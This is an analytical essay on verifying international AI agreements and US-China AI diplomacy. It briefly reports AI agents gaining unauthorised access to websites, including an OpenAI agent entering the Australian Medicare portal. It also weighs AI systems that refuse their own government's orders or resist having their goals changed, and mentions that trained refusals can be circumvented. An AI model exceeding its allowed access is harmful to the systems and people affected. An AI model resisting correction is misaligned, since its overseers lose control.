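*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that records all data entering or leaving a data centre. The device would turn the data into hashes, short fingerprints that change if anybody alters the data. The owner would keep the data and the inspector would receive only the hashes. The inspector would later pick some hashes at random, and the owner would have to send the matching data to a sealed facility for checking. If the owner has misreported one record in 1,000, then 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

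As in the warhead test, the inspected side has to commit before it knows what the inspector will choose. The owner can also watch the line to the inspector to confirm that only hashes are leaving. The device wouldn't prevent secret training, but it would make the resulting model hard to send out by cable. Guards would still have to stop people from carrying it out on a disk. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for a few months.

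Inspectors could check the declared runs by repeating parts of them. Developers save copies of a model as they train it. An inspector would pick two consecutive copies at random and have trusted computers repeat the declared steps, starting from the first copy. If the developer did extra training in between, the result shouldn't match the second copy.

The check could take place in a small facility that both sides guard. The inspecting side would supply and protect the computers, and the inspected side would control what left the building. The code, data and model would go in, and only a verdict would come out. Such a facility is an information barrier, so it has the problem that Glaser and colleagues wanted to avoid. If it leaked, the rival could get the finished model.

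Repeating a run is difficult because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different equipment. Inspectors have to allow a margin for honest differences, and *OVIG* (2026) warns that a cheat may be able to exploit it. Research systems such as *ReplayAudit* (2026) and *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) already repeat selected parts of a training job, but they are designed to let customers check a company that adapts models for them. *ReplayAudit* also relies on the company disclosing intermediate versions of the model, and a government would be reluctant to disclose its own.

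To rule out undeclared runs, inspectors can add up the work they have verified and see how much computing time is left. In 100 days, a data centre with 10,000 chips has a million chip-days available. A run at the cap takes 290,000 of them, so inspectors have to account for at least 71% of the total. That share rises with the number of chips, to 97% for a country with 100,000 and 99.7% for one with a million.

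### Chips that report on themselves

In principle, a chip could keep a signed record of its own work and reveal only whether that work complied with the rules. Some AI chips already have part of the necessary technology. The UK's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined to run confidential safety tests. But those partners wanted the pilot to succeed, while a government that planned to cheat would own the chips and try to break their security.

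Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips would withstand such an attack. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's security features of this type. Manufacturers usually can't fix a hardware flaw after making the chip, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. American and Chinese officials would also have to trust chips designed by the other country's companies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still classes this method as needing research before governments could rely on it.

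A separate device attached to existing chips, like the one Aarne and Petrie studied, would avoid replacing them. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

### People who might talk

Governments can also rely on the fact that large projects are hard to keep secret. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94%, compared with 18% for a team of 20. A government could therefore hide a project by keeping the team small and choosing loyal staff, and this will become easier as AI takes over more of the research.

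Rewards and protection could make people more willing to report violations. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) points to an American programme that gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties collected in financial cases and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. The paper suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Inspectors could also interview staff, using questions agreed in advance to protect unrelated secrets. Intelligence agencies can gather evidence without permission, but the side being monitored can't control what they learn.

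Baker and colleagues list six layers of verification: security features in chips, devices that record traffic, sensors combined with repeated runs, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. In principle, each layer could check all four things inspectors have to establish. Two independent layers that each had a 20% chance of catching a cheat would together have a 36% chance, slightly more than the 32% needed for deterrence in the earlier inspection game. The layers can also protect one another. A government would need engineers to tamper with chips or sensors, and any of them might reveal the tampering.

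The six layers are probably less independent than they look, since a small and loyal team could defeat both whistleblowing and interviews. Only the three layers that depend on people are available at short notice. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until research advances substantially.

### Why algorithms and small runs are harder to check

A large training run needs a large building, a lot of electricity and thousands of chips, whereas developing a better algorithm may take only a few researchers and a small computer. Scher cites a finding that around half of the algorithmic innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100s to develop, or about 10²¹ operations. That is one ten-thousandth of the cap in the example. He knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

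Rules on algorithms also require inspectors to see more than a cap on computing does. To enforce a cap, they only need to know how much computing a run used. To enforce a ban on certain algorithms, somebody has to read and understand the code, which may contain a company's most valuable secrets. Scher suggests that an AI system could read the code and report only violations. Both governments would then have to trust that system and be sure it had seen all the code.

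Inspectors would have some advantages. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips to test them. Scher also estimates that only tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. But AI systems may soon do much of this research, and they are easy to copy and harder to find than people.

Better algorithms would also weaken a cap on training runs, as Scott Alexander warned about Plan A. If they halved the computing needed for a given capability every year, a model that took 2,900 chips and 100 days to train would need about 90 chips for the same 100 days after five years. The governments would then have to lower the cap and search for much smaller sites, or restrict research on algorithms as well.

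### Where secrecy still gets in the way

Sealed records and trusted facilities could make possible some agreements that would otherwise fail. In the earlier example, where the work was hard to recognise and many secrets were nearby, halving what inspectors learn would reduce the security loss from 2.5 to about 1.3, less than the agreement's value of 1.5. But the methods that expose the least also need the most research. Governments that wanted a cap on training runs soon would have to let inspectors into their data centres and accept that the inspectors might learn more than they should.

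Better technology at declared sites does not reveal hidden ones. The warhead test has the same limit, since it can authenticate only the objects a government presents. To confirm that a suspicious building contains no AI chips, somebody probably has to go inside, and the building may hold unrelated military secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows short-notice inspections of any site in a member state, which the state cannot refuse. According to Scher, no member has ever used this power.

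## Can rival governments convince each other of restraint?

Although inspectors can show a government that its rival is keeping the rules today, they can't show what the rival will do once it is far ahead. A government that fears how its rival would use that lead may prefer to attack while it still can. Political scientists call this preventive war, because the attacker wants to prevent a future shift in power.

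In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could persuade its adversaries that they don't need to attack. They use "restraint" to mean not using AI to threaten another country's survival. This is narrower than a pause, since the United States could still develop AI as fast as it liked.

### Why a lead could provoke an attack

Some strategists think that powerful AI could give one country a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to get its way indefinitely through every form of power. Patell and Guest are not sure this is possible, because the country would have to protect itself from nuclear retaliation. But a rival that believed it was possible might still start a war to prevent it, even at some risk of nuclear escalation.

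In the earlier example of a pre-emptive attack, with domination rated at 10 and war at 2, a state attacked if it saw more than a 20% chance of being dominated. A rival with the same values might see only a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, and a 50% chance that the United States would get it first. It would then attack only if it saw more than an 80% chance that the United States would exploit that advantage.

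Patell and Guest think real governments have such doubts, so fairly modest reassurance might be enough to prevent a war. That reassurance might also need to last only until the rival catches up.

### Four games about unused power

In Fearon's games, a state tries to show that it will fight if challenged. Patell and Guest invert them, so that a state tries to show that it will not use its power:

1. State A is either restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. A restrained state gains nothing by exploiting its rival, while an aggressive one gains D.
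2. A chooses a signal of size m.
3. State B sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive war, which costs each side c.
4. If B holds off, A obtains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. Exploitation harms B by more than c.

The four games differ only in when A pays for its signal. The last column of the table uses the illustrative values c = 2 and D = 4.

| Signal | When A loses m | What it achieves |
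|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | only if it exploits its advantage | even an aggressive A holds back if m is at least 4 |
| Sunk costs | at once, whatever happens next | no reassurance |
| Installment costs | later, whether or not it exploits its advantage | no reassurance |
| Reducible costs | at once, but it recovers m by holding back | even an aggressive A holds back if m is at least 4 |

Sunk and installment costs don't show that a state is restrained, because an aggressive state has more to gain from avoiding a war. A restrained state would accept a loss of up to 2 to avoid one, while an aggressive state would accept up to 6, since peace also gives it the chance to dominate B. The aggressive state can therefore copy any signal that a restrained state would be willing to send. Once it has its advantage, its remaining costs are the same whatever it does, so they give it no reason to hold back.

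Tied hands and reducible costs can work because they penalise exploitation. In the basic games both types send the same signal, so B never learns which type it faces, but it doesn't need to know if neither will exploit it. The types separate only if an aggressive state fears leaving its advantage unused, perhaps because B might catch up. With these numbers, that fear must be worth at least 2 and the penalty must be at least 6. The aggressive state then reveals itself by accepting a war.

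It is difficult to make m large enough. Audience costs are weak, as Yoder describes, and other countries may be unable to punish a state that has outgrown them. A deposit that looks enormous today could be trivial to a country that AI has made much richer. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem.

### When a government changes its mind

A sincere promise can also fail because the people in charge change, or because power changes them. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. If p is the chance that a restrained state becomes aggressive before it gains its advantage, and H is the harm to B from exploitation, B will hold off only if

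p ≤ c/H.

With c at 2 and H at 10, the limit is 20%. If each of two presidential elections has a 12% chance of bringing a change of leadership, the chance of at least one change is about 23%, which is enough for B to attack even a government it believes to be entirely sincere. The calculation assumes that the new leaders would accept the penalty to gain dominance. A large enough penalty would restrain them too, but nobody can know in advance how large it must be.

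Patell and Guest propose a foreclosure guarantee, a step taken now that would make exploiting a rival very hard or impossible later. Unlike a signal of present intent, it would protect the rival even if future leaders had new aims, because they would lack the means to act on them. For example, the United States could build AI systems that lack the most threatening abilities, or that refuse to use them even when the government orders them to.

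Nobody yet knows how to provide such a guarantee:

- **Control:** users can still get AI systems to do things that developers trained them to refuse, and anyone with the model weights can cheaply undo the training.
- **Verification:** adversaries would have to check every system they knew about and rule out secret ones.
- **New inventions:** research that looks harmless could produce weapons that work without the AI.
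- **Successors:** a system that refuses to help attack a rival might still help build another system that doesn't refuse.

Each AI system could agree to help build only successors that carry the same guarantee. But this would deliberately make the systems' goals harder to change, and developers want to be able to correct those goals if they turn out to be dangerous. It could also lock in badly chosen principles, since stronger protection against harmful changes makes good changes harder too.

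### What the United States could do

Patell and Guest propose seven measures that the government could begin soon, which are listed first in the table, and three that they consider speculative.

| Measure | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy | regular talks renew assurances and prepare stronger commitments | assurances are cheap talk |
| Model specifications | developers write respect for sovereignty into the documents that define how their AI should behave | the AI may not comply |
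| Limits in chips | hardware keeps certain abilities out of AI systems | the technology may be years away |
| Appointments | officials with a record of restraint take senior posts | power may change them |
| Rules for government AI | officials monitor and audit any removal of safeguards | they add only modest obstacles |
| Secret weapons programmes | more members of Congress learn about weapons derived from AI | rivals may infer that such weapons are near |
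| War powers | the president must consult Congress before a first strike | the law may define war too narrowly |
| Escrow | a third party holds American assets and keeps them if the United States breaks its word | the United States might take them back by force |
| Active shields | weapons can fire only in response to aggression | either side might deceive the sensors |
| Automatic degradation | a first strike triggers the locking or destruction of key American assets | a false alarm could be disastrous |

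They expect any one near-term measure to be inadequate but think several together might be enough. The details of each measure matter, though. A 2014 bill on war powers covered only combat "involving members of the armed forces" that lasted more than a week, so it might not have applied to a brief strike by AI weapons.

Computing power may be the most promising asset to place in escrow. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, while the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. This avoids having to decide when to return the deposit. An aggressive government could simply wait for a fixed return date.

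Patell and Guest address the objection that restraining the government may seem irrelevant because companies develop America's most powerful AI. They reply that the government already buys AI for military use and may become more closely involved with the companies. Adversaries may also assume a connection that doesn't exist. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo mastered the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

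Critics might also call reassurance an undue concession to adversaries. Patell and Guest answer that restraint would benefit the United States by making a damaging war less likely, and that during the Cold War the country sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of victory. This reply is strongest if preventive war is a serious possibility, and the analysts they cite disagree widely about whether it is. Patell and Guest leave open how the United States could stop adversaries from using the threat of war to demand further commitments.

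### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have taken mostly diplomatic measures. On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system of AI incident alerts to Chinese officials in New York. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the discussion did not include chip export controls. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (Global Times, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described the two sides' first AI dialogue as part of their regular trade consultations.

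Presidents Trump and Xi approved an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents at their summit in Washington. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) quotes the White House announcing a "US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The Chinese foreign ministry used almost identical language but called the first the "China-US AI Dialogue", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The White House said the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the Chinese ministry kept the older term.

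On 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings and that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. He also warned that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". No written statement released after the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese news agency Xinhua gave a more general account, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI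 under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what they would be, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. The governments scheduled the next round of their AI dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from Taiwan's United Daily News site (聯合新聞網).

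The incident channel was also short of detail. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements left three basic matters undefined:

- which incidents a government should report
- who would staff the channel
- what either side should do after an alert.

Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told the American broadcaster VOA that unauthorised access by an AI agent to websites in either country was a likely trigger for an alert. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected alerts to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The first threshold would produce far more alerts than the second, since OpenAI alone has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity.

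### What the channel can show

The channel requires little more than some staff and a means of communication, and neither government gave up anything valuable for it. Agreeing to it is very weak evidence of restraint, because a government racing in secret would agree just as readily. A secret project that goes well isn't an incident. The human-control agreement is also weak evidence, because outsiders can't easily see who made a military decision, and a human can order an attack on a weaker rival as easily as a machine can.

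A communication channel between rival governments could help prevent a war that neither wants. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, asks how either government would convince the other that an AI agent's break-in wasn't a deliberate attack. Suppose an American agent gets into a Chinese power grid, and Beijing initially thinks there is an 80% chance that this was an accident. If Washington would call it an accident whether or not it was one, Beijing's estimate should stay at 80% after hearing that claim. If Washington always reports real accidents but would lie about only a quarter of deliberate attacks, the same claim should raise Beijing's estimate to 94%.

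The most convincing alert would arrive before Beijing had noticed anything and include the information needed to stop the agent. An honest government would usually lose little by sending it, while an attacker would ruin its own attack. However, the information might expose a company's secrets or a security flaw, and Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how the governments protect sensitive information.

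A government can't report an incident it doesn't know about. Triolo says the United States and China first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. OpenAI was late to disclose its agent's entry into the Australian Medicare portal. If the portal had been Chinese, Beijing might have found the agent before Washington heard about it.

### Lessons from the hotline

Washington and Moscow set up a teleprinter hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, when important messages had taken hours to arrive. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying to the scene to investigate. Soviet ships were already following the American fleet, so Moscow had some means of checking the explanation.

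In 1979 President Carter used the hotline to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited his troops, which Carter publicly called false. The hotline let the two leaders exchange messages quickly, but it didn't ensure that the messages were true or stop either country from building more missiles.

An AI channel would have the same limits, and its messages would often be harder to check. Moscow could watch where aircraft went, but Beijing can't tell from an agent's activity alone whether anyone ordered it. Independent investigators or shared technical records would help if the two governments agreed on them before an incident.

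A channel also doesn't oblige anyone to answer. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The two militaries still talk regularly, and their working group on crisis communication met in Washington in early November 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Regular use could make officials more likely to answer in a crisis and would show them which kinds of alert the other side takes seriously.

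### Mixed signals

Other American statements and policies weaken these reassurances. Before the September summit, Trump said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. At the APEC summit in Shenzhen, he opposed any rules that would "control or stifle" the technology. When he announced the joint guardrails, he added that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*).

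Trump's promise of guardrails is slightly more informative than another vow to win, because it contradicts what he had told his own supporters. But the promise has no content, so he can't break it and it doesn't tie his hands. He also changed his position in two months and could change it back just as quickly, which illustrates the type shift problem. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, he told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", which offers no assurance about their successors.

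Export controls are harder to dismiss as talk because they reduce American companies' sales. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* reports Bessent's view that an American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. But a government that wanted to dominate China would impose the same controls.

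Whatever their motive, controls could increase the fear that leads to preventive war. In the earlier example, the rival sees an even chance that a decisive advantage is possible and an even chance that the United States would get it first. It would attack if it saw more than an 80% chance that the United States would exploit that advantage. If new controls raised the chance of the United States getting it first to 80%, the threshold for attack would fall to 50%. Relaxing the controls would reduce the rival's fear and show some willingness to give up an advantage, but it would also strengthen a rival whose own intentions are uncertain.

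Some other American plans directly contradict Patell and Guest's proposals. Patell and Guest suggest placing chips abroad as a guarantee, but Trump says he won't allow American companies to build data centres outside the country. On 30 September, days after the Washington summit, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. The command could keep humans involved in its decisions, but China would have to trust that it did.

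China's signals are mixed as well. Xi calls for human control of AI, but Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research organisation, says China's armed forces want to use it to make decisions faster than their adversaries. Bessent says China is ordering few of the American chips it is still allowed to buy because it is trying to develop its own. China could be responding sensibly to unreliable supplies, or preparing for a race that the United States could no longer slow down.

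Companies' actions can also confuse rival governments. If Chinese officials treat American developers as part of the state, they may interpret OpenAI's pauses as American restraint and its agents' break-ins as American attacks. The pauses are unlikely to offset the break-ins. In Kim's survey experiment, Americans readily believed signs of hostility but doubted conciliatory gestures, and Chinese officials may react the same way.

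A company's pause can't show what its government would do with a decisive advantage. Even if OpenAI stops a training run, it can't promise that the United States will respect China's sovereignty, and a later administration could buy or commission the systems OpenAI chose not to build. For a pause to reassure Beijing about American intentions, the US government would have to support it publicly and accept limits on its own AI projects.
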